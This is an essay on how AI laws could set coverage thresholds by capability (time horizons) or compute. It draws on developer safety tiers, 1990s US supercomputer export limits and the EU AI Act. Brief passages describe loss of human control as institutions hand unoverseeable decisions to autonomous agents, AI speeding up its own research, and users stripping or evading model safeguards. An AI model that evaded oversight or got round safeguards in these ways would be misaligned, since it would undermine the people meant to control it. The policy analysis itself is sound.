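Many customers are paying for AI that can do longer tasks. A coding agent that can take over an afternoon's work saves an employee much more time than one the employee must check every five minutes. Vendors therefore advertise their models' ability to handle long tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that Anthropic said in late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire chat application like Slack. Moonshot promoted Kimi K3 with a run of several hours in which the model designed a working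 computer chip, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. OpenAI groups its figures on unaided research tasks by how long the work would take a person.

The advertised run times are different from time horizons. Anthropic's claim was about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which METR estimated to have a time horizon of about two hours. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long run can also consist of many short pieces of work.

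Agents that can run for longer also tend to finish harder tasks, because recovering from mistakes helps with both. Vendors compete to improve that ability for reasons unrelated to weapons or escape from human control. As a result, a horizon line will cover some widely used commercial coding assistants and office software.

### The developers' own capability lines

No law uses a horizon line, so nobody has seen how one works in practice. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which each promise extra safeguards for models that reach certain levels of dangerous capability. Both companies have used their biology tiers since 2025.

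OpenAI's "High" tier is for models that could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a model doesn't leave the tier when its rivals improve. In July 2025 ChatGPT agent became the first product OpenAI treated as High, as a precaution and without firm evidence that it could give such help. The reasoning version of GPT-5 followed in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. ChatGPT agent was for paying subscribers, but within a month OpenAI was offering GPT-5 to free users too.

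In April 2025, OpenAI judged that o3 and o4-mini had not reached its High tier, though both were above one hour on METR's time-horizon measure. It reached the same conclusion about gpt-oss-120b, even after training a version to be more dangerous.

Anthropic's counterpart, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), combines filters against weapons-related requests with stronger protection against theft of the model. Claude Opus 4 was the first model to receive it, again as a precaution. Prices in the table are Anthropic's list prices at release, and the horizons come from METR's original suite.

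| Model | Released | Price per million output tokens | Time horizon | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | $75 | 1 h 26 min | ASL-3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | $15 | 1 h 15 min | ASL-2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | $75 | 1 h 54 min | ASL-3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | $15 | 2 h 2 min | ASL-3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | $5 | Not measured | ASL-2 |
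| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | $25 | 4 h 49 min | ASL-3 |

The lowest price of an ASL-3 model fell from $75 to $15 in four months because Anthropic moved its mid-priced line up from ASL-2. Its cheapest line, Haiku, stayed below ASL-3. Anthropic's cheaper models thus lagged behind its best one, just as open-weight models lag behind closed ones across the industry.

Changes to the tiers do not explain this spread. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, before any product was in the High tier. In May, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 safeguards to protect against the most sophisticated insiders. This made the safeguards easier to meet but did not change the danger level that triggers them. The record is harder to follow after February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy.

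The companies' decisions are imperfect evidence about a legal line because each company ran its own tests, chose when to be cautious, and could release a model with the safeguards in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore remained an ordinary commercial product after it joined the tier, and most customers rarely encountered its filters.

Another of Anthropic's lines is crossed when AI speeds up the company's own research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 Anthropic said its models had not reached it. According to 80,000 Hours, METR investigated inside the company and estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Cotra, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says Anthropic's systems appear to have crossed the line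 already. On METR's central estimates, AI contributes about 0.8 of the extra year, which is so close to the line that whether Anthropic has crossed it depends on how one reads the company's definition.

Ordinary products would take much longer to cross this line, because the effect it measures depends on Anthropic's computing power and staff as well as on the model. If a bank buys access to the same model to maintain its payment software, the model's time horizon is unchanged, but the bank does not speed up AI research.

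## When covering ordinary systems is an error

Coding assistants and office software cross a fixed time-horizon line soon after the best models do. That suggests a general objection to capability lines: they go wrong by covering too much, just as compute lines go wrong by missing efficient models. Written out in steps, the objection is:

1. As AI improves, more and more systems cross a fixed capability line.
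2. Most of those systems are ordinary products.
3. Ordinary products lack the property that the law is meant to catch.
4. The line is therefore over-inclusive, and becomes more so each year.

METR's measurements support the first two steps of the argument. Time horizons cannot support the third, which the conclusion depends on, because "ordinary" only describes how many people use a product, what it costs and what people use it for. If most drivers in a town do 60 km/h where the limit is 50, the limit catches many ordinary people, but 60 may still be too fast for the children crossing the road. Whether an ordinary AI system lacks the property a threshold targets depends on what that property is.

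### If the target is the frontier

For a legislature that wants to cover only the most advanced models, the third step is true by definition, because a product that dozens of competitors can match is not at the frontier. By June 2026, METR had measured 19 models with time horizons of at least one hour. If the frontier then consisted of models with horizons of at least eight hours, half the longest METR had established, only Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol would belong to it. A one-hour line would also cover the other 16 models, an over-inclusion of 84%.

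Fixed capability thresholds and fixed compute thresholds can both produce this error, because it comes from keeping the threshold fixed. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) warn that rules tied to an absolute level of capability would affect ever smaller developers and might one day affect individual citizens. They consider this impractical and undesirable, and think that rules tied to relative performance may remain more feasible.

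### If the target is a fixed level of danger

A model does not become less dangerous because more people use it, and under SB 53 its help with a weapon still counts when rival models offer the same. Wide access can even increase the total harm. Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain of steps from a capability to its damage: people gain access to a system, someone uses it in a harmful way, the attempt succeeds, and further damage follows. As a rough formula, the expected harm in a year is

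harm = A × u × s × d

where A is the number of people with access, u is the share of them who attempt misuse, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d is the average damage when it does. Suppose that 10 million people have access to some capability, one in a million attempts an attack, 1% of attacks succeed, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If cheaper models extend access to 100 million people and nothing else changes, the toll rises to 1,000.

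Other things may change, however. Bernardi and colleagues use the term societal adaptation for anything that reduces the expected harm from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. They divide it into three kinds, which correspond to the last three factors in the formula:

- Avoidance makes misuse harder or riskier to attempt. A company can hide its employees' contact details from people who might send them fraudulent emails, and a government can punish the senders.
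- Defence makes attempts fail, for example because employees have learned to recognise such emails.
- Remedy limits the damage after an attempt succeeds, as backup power does when an attack on the electricity grid cuts off a hospital.

If adaptation halved u, s and d, the harm would fall by a factor of eight. In the example, this would not quite offset the tenfold increase in access, and 125 people would die. The third step of the objection therefore holds only where defences and habits have improved enough to make the capability safe at its new level of access.

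Societies have managed this with other technologies, though often slowly. Bernardi and colleagues note that speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths in the United Kingdom, but that governments took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood.

AI may leave much less time. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between a capability's appearance in leading models and its spread to everyone else. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do, and they can strengthen power companies' computer systems, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to make vaccines quickly. Toner offers these as examples and doesn't claim expertise in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

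Choosing a higher line would not lengthen the buffer, because followers would still cross it only months after the leaders. Toner suggests gaining time by delaying the open release of new capabilities and forecasting dangerous ones earlier. She accepts that the buffer may still be too short, especially if several threats arrive together or a new technique suddenly improves models that people have already downloaded.

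In 2025, OpenAI said its Deep Research tool was on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats, which Toner takes as a sign that the buffer for that capability had begun. By August, OpenAI was offering free users, with safeguards, a model that it treated as having reached that level. One defence had already weakened in January, when President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order, whose DNA screening rules Toner mentions as a model for further measures.

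Neither Toner nor Bernardi and colleagues estimate whether any AI capability has become safer since it first appeared, and a legislature cannot assume that it has.

The existence of thirty equivalent models does not show that a developer's product is harmless. The developer might argue that covering its product achieves nothing, since a criminal could use any of the others, and that may be true of one product. But if all 31 developers made this argument and the legislature accepted it, anyone could use the dangerous capability and none of its suppliers would have any safety duties.

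### If the target is autonomy

Some proposals would keep AI as a tool that people direct and check. They aim to limit autonomy itself, and a long time horizon is a more direct sign of autonomy than of a danger such as help with a weapon.

Bernardi and colleagues explain how autonomous AI could cause unintended harm. Companies, governments and armed forces give decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better than people. In time, AI makes many high-stakes decisions that nobody can oversee effectively. These decisions may become so hard to check that people use other AI systems to audit them.

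On this view, widespread use is part of the harm. One company using an agent that works alone for a week poses little threat to human control of society, but thousands of companies and ministries relying on such agents could. If half of all office software crossed a 40-hour threshold, the threshold would be covering what the people who set it were worried about.

If many systems cross the threshold, the rule could simply apply widely, as a speed limit applies to nearly every driver, and companies would go on using the software under whatever supervision the law required. But so many institutions could also depend on autonomous systems that the government no longer dares to enforce the rule. Barnett classes society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and the release of autonomous models as almost impossible to reverse. A government in that position might reasonably repeal the rule,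 but it would be giving up its aim rather than correcting a threshold that covered too many systems.

Toner does not extend her argument about adaptation to the loss of control over AI. She writes that people have long experience of new tools in the wrong hands, but none of machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues do suggest some defences, such as requiring human approval for certain decisions. They give the example of a 2023 bill in Congress to prevent AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own.

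Even when a law targets autonomy, a time-horizon line can cover too many systems, because time horizon measures what a system could do alone, not what its users let it do alone. A hospital might use a model with a 40-hour horizon only to suggest treatments, each of which a doctor approves. Covering the hospital's system is a mistake if the legislature is concerned with autonomy in actual use, but not if it is concerned with the ability to act autonomously.

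### Three hard cases

Suppose in 2028 a law covers every system with a time horizon above eight hours, while the leading systems have horizons of several weeks. The table shows how well the law would handle three hypothetical systems.

| System | Covered? | Target: the frontier | Target: a fixed level of danger | Target: autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping agent, 12 hours | Yes | Over-inclusion | Over-inclusion if it can do only bookkeeping | Correct |
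| Model with dangerous biological knowledge, 20 minutes | No | Correct | Under-inclusion | Correct |
| General model, 10 hours with tools and 20 minutes without | Only with tools | Over-inclusion with tools | Under-inclusion without tools, if users can add them and the model is then dangerous | Correct in both forms |

The bookkeeping agent reconciles a company's accounts overnight. If it can do nothing else, a legislature concerned with danger has no reason to cover it. But its developer may have simply told a general-purpose model to do only bookkeeping, and that model may also be able to break into the company's bank. Bernardi and colleagues note that small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from a model whose parameters they have, and that users can often get around safeguards without such access. A regulator would therefore have to test the underlying model as well as the product.

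If the target is autonomy, whether covering ordinary systems is an error depends on how broadly the legislature defines autonomy. An agent that works all night without supervision is autonomous in the ordinary sense. A narrower target, such as high-stakes decisions without human oversight, would probably exclude that agent unless it could move large sums of money.

The biology model can explain to a novice how to grow a pathogen, but it loses track of any project that takes a person longer than 20 minutes. A threshold set at eight-hour tasks would miss both this model and the protein-design model ESM3, because the test measures a different ability from the dangerous one. Adaptation also affects how much harm this error does. If every supplier of synthetic DNA screened its orders reliably, the same advice would be less useful to an attacker.

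With the general model, it is unclear exactly what the law should test. Heim and Koessler use "model" for the trained parameters and source code, and "system" for everything around them, including the interface and any calls to other models. Our model can complete ten-hour tasks with a web browser and a programming environment, but only 20-minute tasks in a plain chat window.

A legislature concerned with danger should test the model with the best tools that users could realistically attach, because anyone can attach tools to an open-weight model, and customers who reach a closed model through a programming interface often can too. A legislature concerned with autonomy in use has more reason to judge each product as sold. A chat window cannot carry out a plan by itself, so a law that covered it just because the same model powers an agent elsewhere would be over-inclusive.

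### American limits on computer speed

Governments have already tried a fixed capability threshold on a fast-improving technology. From the 1990s the United States restricted exports of computers above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An MTOPS figure, like a time horizon, describes what a finished product can do rather than what went into making it, but it can be calculated from the machine's design without a test.

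In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers according to the risk they posed. It required no licence for exports to close allies in tier 1, and essentially prohibited exports to tier 4 countries such as Iran and Libya. Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, had one limit for civilian buyers and a stricter one of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers. *Export Controls* (1998), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, is an early review of this system.

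| Change | Civilian limit for tier 3 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The August 2000 change also ended the separate treatment of military buyers in tier 3, according to the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computer Export*. Over six years, the civilian limit rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months.

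Congress tried to slow the process. American computers had turned up at Russian and Chinese military research sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*. Seventeen of them had gone illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. A law of November 1997 required exporters to notify the government before they shipped any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If another agency objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence.

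To raise this notification level, the President had to send Congress a report and wait 180 days. The report had to cover whether other countries could supply computers of that speed, all the significant military uses for them, and the effect of those uses on national security.

### The Power Mac G4

In 1999 Apple released the Power Mac G4, a consumer desktop computer. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) lists its 400 MHz processor at 2,469 MTOPS, 23% above the notification level. Steve Jobs boasted that the government had classified the machine as a supercomputer. Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* describes an Apple advertisement that surrounded it with tanks and called Pentium PCs "harmless". GAO lists a single 733 MHz Pentium III at 1,710 MTOPS, below the notification level, but two together at 3,177, above it.

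The tier 3 export rules for Apple's Power Mac G4 were milder than a ban. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* repeats Jobs's claim that the government had banned exports of the G4 to some 50 countries. But under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), Apple could sell a G4 to a civilian customer in India without a licence if it notified the bureau first. Only sales to buyers connected with the military or with weapons programmes needed a licence. The bureau estimated that its export form took 40 to 45 minutes to complete. The 1997 law also created a lot of work for a desktop computer, because it required officials to check on every such machine after delivery.

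The White House had announced in July 1999 that it would raise the notification level to 6,500 MTOPS, but the 180-day wait delayed the change until 23 January 2000. The G4 was therefore subject to a limit that the government had already decided to raise.

The G4 may not have been harmless. The Department of Energy had concluded in 1998 that a new nuclear state could design simple weapons on personal computers. It also found that India and Pakistan might now make better use of computers between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS in their weapons programmes, because their nuclear tests that May had given them data to work with. Both the G4 and the "harmless" Pentium were within that range. The tests had therefore made such computers more dangerous in those two countries, even though the computers were no faster than before.

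### Harmless machines or hopeless controls

In the report to Congress that accompanied the July 1999 change, the President wrote that it was impossible to find a speed below which computers were useless for significant military purposes. Computers at the newly released speeds could help with aircraft design, radar and submarine detection. According to the report, they would have needed controls if they had not been too widely available to control.

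The numbers fit this explanation, because the government based the limits on the machines coming to market rather than on any finding about what they could do in a weapons laboratory. Intel expected a computer with eight of its next Pentium processors to reach 12,251 MTOPS, and the government set the limit at 12,300. In August 2000 the government expected machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, and set the limit at 28,000. IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions* reports that the government based the 2002 increase mainly on systems with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors.

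GAO doubted that computer exports were as hard to control as the government said. The 1996 limits relied on a Stanford University study that concluded, without supporting data, that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable. American firms and their partners dominated the market, and the main foreign suppliers, in Japan and Germany, had similar export rules. The Defense Department spoke of millions of four- and eight-processor systems, while an industry study predicted sales of about 550,000 four-processor and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor systems in 2000. GAO also criticized the government for never defining "widely available" or "uncontrollable".

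The case for futility looked much stronger a year later, when GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that the system was ineffective because buyers could link many slow, uncontrolled computers into a cluster. Engineers had already used readily available parts to build clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security". But officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that a cluster was harder to operate than to build, so a limit on single machines may still have inconvenienced weapons designers.

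In August 2000 the government also told Congress that most tier 2 and tier 3 countries had too little experience to use fast computers for military work. This is the right kind of argument for raising a threshold meant to limit danger, since a computer poses little military threat where nobody can use it for weapons. But the study behind this claim said that its authors lacked the information to judge which countries could use which applications, and the President's report acknowledged that Russia and China had the necessary expertise.

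GAO found 172 military applications that had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 on computers rated between 20,000 and 28,000. The count shows that the released computers had military uses, but not that those uses required such fast computers. Military users, like other customers, tend to run their programs on the fastest computer they can afford.

On another reading, the rising limits were correct. American policy also aimed to maintain a military advantage over potential adversaries, and a computer that anyone can buy doesn't provide one, so the limit had to rise as the best machines improved. The government was pursuing both a fixed target and a relative one, much as SB 53 does, and a single limit could not meet both targets for long.

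### The change of measure in 2006

By 2006 officials had concluded that MTOPS itself was a poor proxy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) says that the old formula treated clusters of cheap, off-the-shelf processors as equal to specialised vector supercomputers, which were much more valuable for military work. The formula also counted simple operations added to ordinary chips for handling sound and video, which overstated the chips' scientific performance by up to a factor of two. If that was true of the G4, its useful speed may have been as low as 1,235 MTOPS, well below the 1999 notification level.

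The new measure, the weighted teraFLOPS (WT), counts only high-precision arithmetic. It multiplies a vector processor's speed by 0.9 and any other processor's by 0.3. With the new limit at 0.75 WT, a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations a second, and an ordinary machine above 2.5 trillion. This change did correct over-inclusion, because it released machines for being less useful for the work that worried the government, not just for being common.

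Availability still influenced the limit. The bureau said that the choice of 0.75 WT took account of Chinese clusters already among the world's 500 fastest computers. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the President had again not fully addressed the three subjects required by law. By February 2011, the government was preparing to raise the new limit too, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

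Some very low limits survived all these changes. In 2006, an anti-terrorism control still applied to computers above 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386 chip from the 1980s. Nearly every computer on sale exceeded that limit, but the bureau converted it to the new measure and kept it, presumably because it was meant to restrict certain countries and not just unusually fast machines. Another limit, 500 MTOPS in a rule on licence processing, survived because officials forgot to update it each time they raised the main limits.

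### Over-inclusion, futility and burden

People who say that a threshold covers too much may be making any of three complaints, and the export limits drew all three at once. One way to separate the complaints is to imagine that the government could enforce the rule perfectly and at no cost.

A rule is over-inclusive if enforcing it perfectly would prevent none of the harm it targets, because the systems it covers lack the property it is meant to catch. The remedy is a better measure or a higher threshold, as in 2006.

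A rule is futile if perfect enforcement would prevent harm but real enforcement cannot. Raising the threshold then saves wasted effort but does not make anyone safer, so the government has to deal with the danger by other means. In 2000 GAO accordingly recommended that the Defense Department determine what countermeasures the United States needed against military improvements that other countries had gained from both licensed and unlicensed computers.

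If enforcement works but its burden outweighs the harm it prevents, the government can reduce the duties, help companies meet them or hire more staff, all without changing the threshold. The Stanford study argued that tracking computers below 7,000 MTOPS would unreasonably burden the industry, but it did not calculate the cost. GAO noted that tier 3 countries bought only 6% of America's exports of such computers. After the 1996 changes, the number of licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Part of the burden moved to exporters, who now had to judge for themselves whether a Chinese customer was civilian or military.

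Toner argues against long-term restrictions on AI because they would become futile and burdensome. She imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Inspections would become more invasive and less effective, although the bombs would be as dangerous as ever. She concludes that governments should prepare for the spread of dangerous AI instead of trying to prevent it indefinitely, which does not support the view that widely available systems are harmless.

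A threshold that only triggers a closer look, as Heim and Koessler recommend for AI, may be in the right place even if most of the systems that cross it turn out to be safe. For example, between November 1997 and August 1999 the government approved 4,092 fast computers for tier 3 countries, and GAO estimated that only 141 of them, or 3.4%, might have been going to sensitive users. Officials could clear the buyers of the other computers only because exporters had to identify them first. Such a review is justified only if the few cases it finds are worth the burden of examining every system that crosses the threshold.

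### Where AI differs from computers

The export rules on computers could stop a sale, whereas the American state laws on AI mainly require developers to disclose information. A ban on selling something fails if buyers can get it elsewhere. A duty to report serious incidents can still be useful when a hundred companies sell similar models, and may be more useful because there are more incidents to learn from. The objection that a rule is futile is therefore weaker against today's AI laws than it was against the export rules. It would be stronger if legislators used a capability threshold to prohibit models.

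A ban would be harder to enforce for AI than for computers. Every computer has to be manufactured and delivered, and nuclear controls likewise depend on enriched uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* describes that uranium as a physical bottleneck. A trained model is a file, and Barnett puts the largest open-weight models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. He writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few can run it. If a dangerous model leaks, control can become futile within days, while computers took years to spread.

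AI also improves faster than computers did. Computer limits doubled every 15 months, so if the best machines on sale kept pace with the limits, their speed would have risen by about a third during a 180-day review. AI time horizons that double every four months would nearly triple in the same period. Congress had cut the wait to 60 days by 2006, but even in that time horizons would grow by about 40%.

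The export rules also assumed that danger came from the buyer. Officials asked who wanted a computer and what for, and they could approve a G4 for an architect in Bombay while refusing one to a weapons laboratory in the same city. Screening buyers works for AI when the concern is misuse, but not when it is autonomy, since even a well-intentioned bank could lose control of an agent it allowed to run its payments.

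## What combined and frontier-relative lines correct

A legislature has alternatives to a single fixed line. It could put a compute line and a time-horizon line in the same law, use compute to decide which models must take a capability test, or tie its line to the best models of the day. The European Union's AI Act contains parts of all three designs.

### Requiring both lines or either one

Suppose a law sets a compute line at 10^26 operations and a horizon line at eight hours. Four hypothetical systems are on the market in late 2026. Albatross comes from a very large training run and can finish long tasks. Ostrich, a video generator, took nearly as much compute but can do almost no software work. Kestrel and Kiwi are both small, but only Kestrel is capable.

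| System in 2026 | Training compute | Time horizon | Covered if the law requires both | Covered if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albatross | 2 × 10^26 | 20 h | Yes | Yes |
| Ostrich | 1.5 × 10^26 | 5 min | No | Yes |
| Kestrel | 6 × 10^24 | 10 h | No | Yes |
| Kiwi | 10^24 | 30 min | No | No |

By late 2029, developers will have trained new systems of each kind. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a fixed hardware budget buys 30% more compute each year, and the time horizons of ordinary products double every seven months. Newcomers can then match Albatross and Kestrel with one twenty-seventh of the compute. The developers of Ostrich and Kiwi spend the same amount as before and get 2.2 times as much compute. Ostrich's successor still makes only videos, but Kiwi's has a time horizon of almost 18 hours.

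| New system in 2029 | Training compute | Time horizon | Covered if the law requires both | Covered if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal of Albatross | 7.4 × 10^24 | 20 h | No | Yes |
| Successor to Ostrich | 3.3 × 10^26 | 5 min | No | Yes |
| Equal of Kestrel | 2.2 × 10^23 | 10 h | No | Yes |
| Successor to Kiwi | 2.2 × 10^24 | 18 h | No | Yes |

If systems become dangerous at a horizon of eight hours, a law that covers only systems above both lines misses one of the two dangerous systems in 2026 and all three new ones in 2029. A developer can avoid such a law by staying below just one of the lines. The law therefore misses every system that the compute line misses, plus those that the horizon line misses, such as a huge model that can explain how to make a biological weapon but fails at long tasks.

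A law that covers any system exceeding either line misses none of the dangerous systems in the example and wrongly covers only Ostrich and its successor. But it covers more systems than either line would alone. If 100 systems exceed the compute line, 150 exceed the horizon line and 60 exceed both, the law covers 100 + 150 − 60 = 190. The overlap shrinks as a share of the total when most new systems are efficient models that cross only the horizon line.

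A legislature that wants to cover only the frontier, however, does better to require that a model cross both lines. If the best horizons double every four months, by late 2029 they will be about 500 times as long as Albatross's, and none of the four newcomers will be near the frontier. Requiring both lines would leave all four out, while accepting either would cover them all. But requiring both would also keep Albatross covered for as long as anyone sells it, and would miss a leading model trained with less than 10^26 operations, as GPT-5 may have been.

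### Compute first, capability second

Heim and Koessler propose using compute first and capabilities second. A developer whose model exceeds the compute line would have to notify the regulator and test the model for dangerous capabilities, and the results would determine which safety measures the developer must take. They want the compute line to ensure that regulators learn about large-scale risks and that companies spend enough on understanding them. They would also let regulators require some precautions based on compute alone, as long as developers can drop any that prove unnecessary.

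In 2026 the developers of Albatross and Ostrich would both have to run tests, but only Albatross's developer would then have to add safeguards. Ostrich's developer would pay only for the tests. Covering a model unnecessarily therefore costs its developer much less than it would under a law that attaches every duty to compute.

Kestrel's developer, however, never has to test anything, so nobody discovers that Kestrel can do ten-hour tasks. The two-stage design requires safeguards for the same systems as a law that applies only to systems that cross both lines, so by 2029 it misses the same three dangerous newcomers. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and expect other regulations to deal with part of the problem.

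A false alarm at the compute line for testing leads only to a round of tests, so the regulator can set that line much lower than a line for safeguards. If efficiency triples each year, a line ten times lower catches a given capability for about 25 months longer. At a catch-up rate of 16-fold a year, the extra time is only ten months. Each tenfold reduction also brings in many more models, and somebody has to test them all or find a quick way to rule most of them out.

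### Exceptions in the EU AI Act

The AI Act lets officials correct the compute line in individual cases. Under *Article 51*, exceeding 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a model has "high impact capabilities", and the European Commission can designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

A developer whose model is above the compute line can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and Ostrich's developer would have a good case. Under Article 52 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Commission can reject arguments that it finds insufficiently substantiated.

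Designation is meant for models like Kestrel. Annex XIII lists the criteria, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a copy of the Act's explanatory text, mentions several of them: the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, input and output types, autonomy, and the tools the model can use. A developer can later ask the Commission to reassess a designated model. According to DATUREX's *Recital 113*, a scientific panel can send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a "qualified alert" about a model that may deserve designation.

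The Act can therefore correct both kinds of error, but not equally well. Ostrich's developer has a strong reason to ask for an exemption, whereas officials have to discover Kestrel's abilities themselves because its developer gains nothing by asking for extra duties.

Even if they do, the law may not let them act for long. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. Kestrel might meet that definition in 2026, but an equally capable model in 2029 would not, however dangerous it was, because the most advanced models would be far ahead. The Commission could then designate it only if it had an impact equivalent to that of a leading model, for example through a very large number of users.

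Article 51(3) of the Act also requires the Commission to amend the compute line itself when this is necessary "to reflect the state of the art", and names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Because the law is aimed at the most advanced models, growth in the largest training runs is a reason to raise the line. artificialintelligenceact.eu notes that the safety chapter of the Act's code of practice assumes that only about 5 to 15 companies will have the extra duties, whereas forecasts put hundreds of models above 10^25 operations within a few years.

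### The record to December 2026

By December 2026 there was no confirmed public record of the Commission amending the threshold, accepting a rebuttal or designating a model. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act that took effect in July, left the threshold at 10^25.

The Commission seems to have given more attention to the compute line than to the exceptions. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that the Commission had moved the criteria for designating models down its list of priorities in an internal document from February. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes the same document and lists a review of the compute line among the year's priorities. It adds that the lower priority did not necessarily mean the Commission would do nothing about the criteria in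 2026.

The institutions are also new. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. The scientific panel's members took up their posts in June. They were still working out the scope of their first tasks when they met on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The lack of designations so far is therefore weak evidence about how the Act will work once the panel is established.

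Several civil-society groups think the EU relies too heavily on what companies say about themselves. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they ask the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results. Without such checks, a developer could avoid even the presumption of systemic risk by understating its compute.

California's SB 53 is less flexible than the European law. The California Department of Technology reviews the line every year but can only recommend changes, which require a new law. The Commission can change the European line by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. SB 53 also has no equivalent of rebuttal or designation. The developer of a weak general-purpose model that exceeds 10^26 operations cannot argue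 for an exemption, and officials cannot add a dangerous model that falls below the line.

A year is a long time between reviews in AI. Horizons that double every four months grow eightfold in a year, and the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third of what it was, even at the moderate rate.

### A basket of benchmarks for the EU

The Commission already has a detailed proposal for measuring high-impact capabilities directly. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest combining several public tests into one score and comparing it with a reference model's score. The study is one of six by outside experts that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published in October 2025, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

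The suggested basket has six tests. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour, and MATH-level-5 has hard mathematics problems. HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. Small subsets of SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench test whether a model can work as an agent on software and machine learning.

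As a demonstration, Hobbhahn and colleagues ran the first four tests on 33 models. They chose the weights by principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum that best captures how the models differ. To find a model's score, a tester writes each result as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiplies it by the test's weight, adds up the four products and subtracts 5.25. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the products are:

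| Test | Weight | GPT-4o's result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.44 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.79 |

The products add up to 6.23, so GPT-4o's score is about 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. The study uses GPT-4o as an illustrative reference model, so a model scoring at least 0.99 would count as having high-impact capabilities. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reached that score.

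Testing every model on the whole basket would be expensive, so the study recommends tiered testing, with cut-offs that it calls illustrative. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The others take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%, and only models that pass this stage take the remaining tests. In the study's data, the MMLU-Pro cut-off alone would have ruled out 19 of the 33 models, and all 19 had lower overall scores than GPT-4o.

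This would fix the main weakness of Heim and Koessler's design by replacing compute with a cheap capability test as the initial filter. Kestrel's developer would have to run MMLU-Pro like everyone else, and most developers already do. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark as too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. The result comes only after training, so a regulator who wants advance notice also needs a compute threshold.

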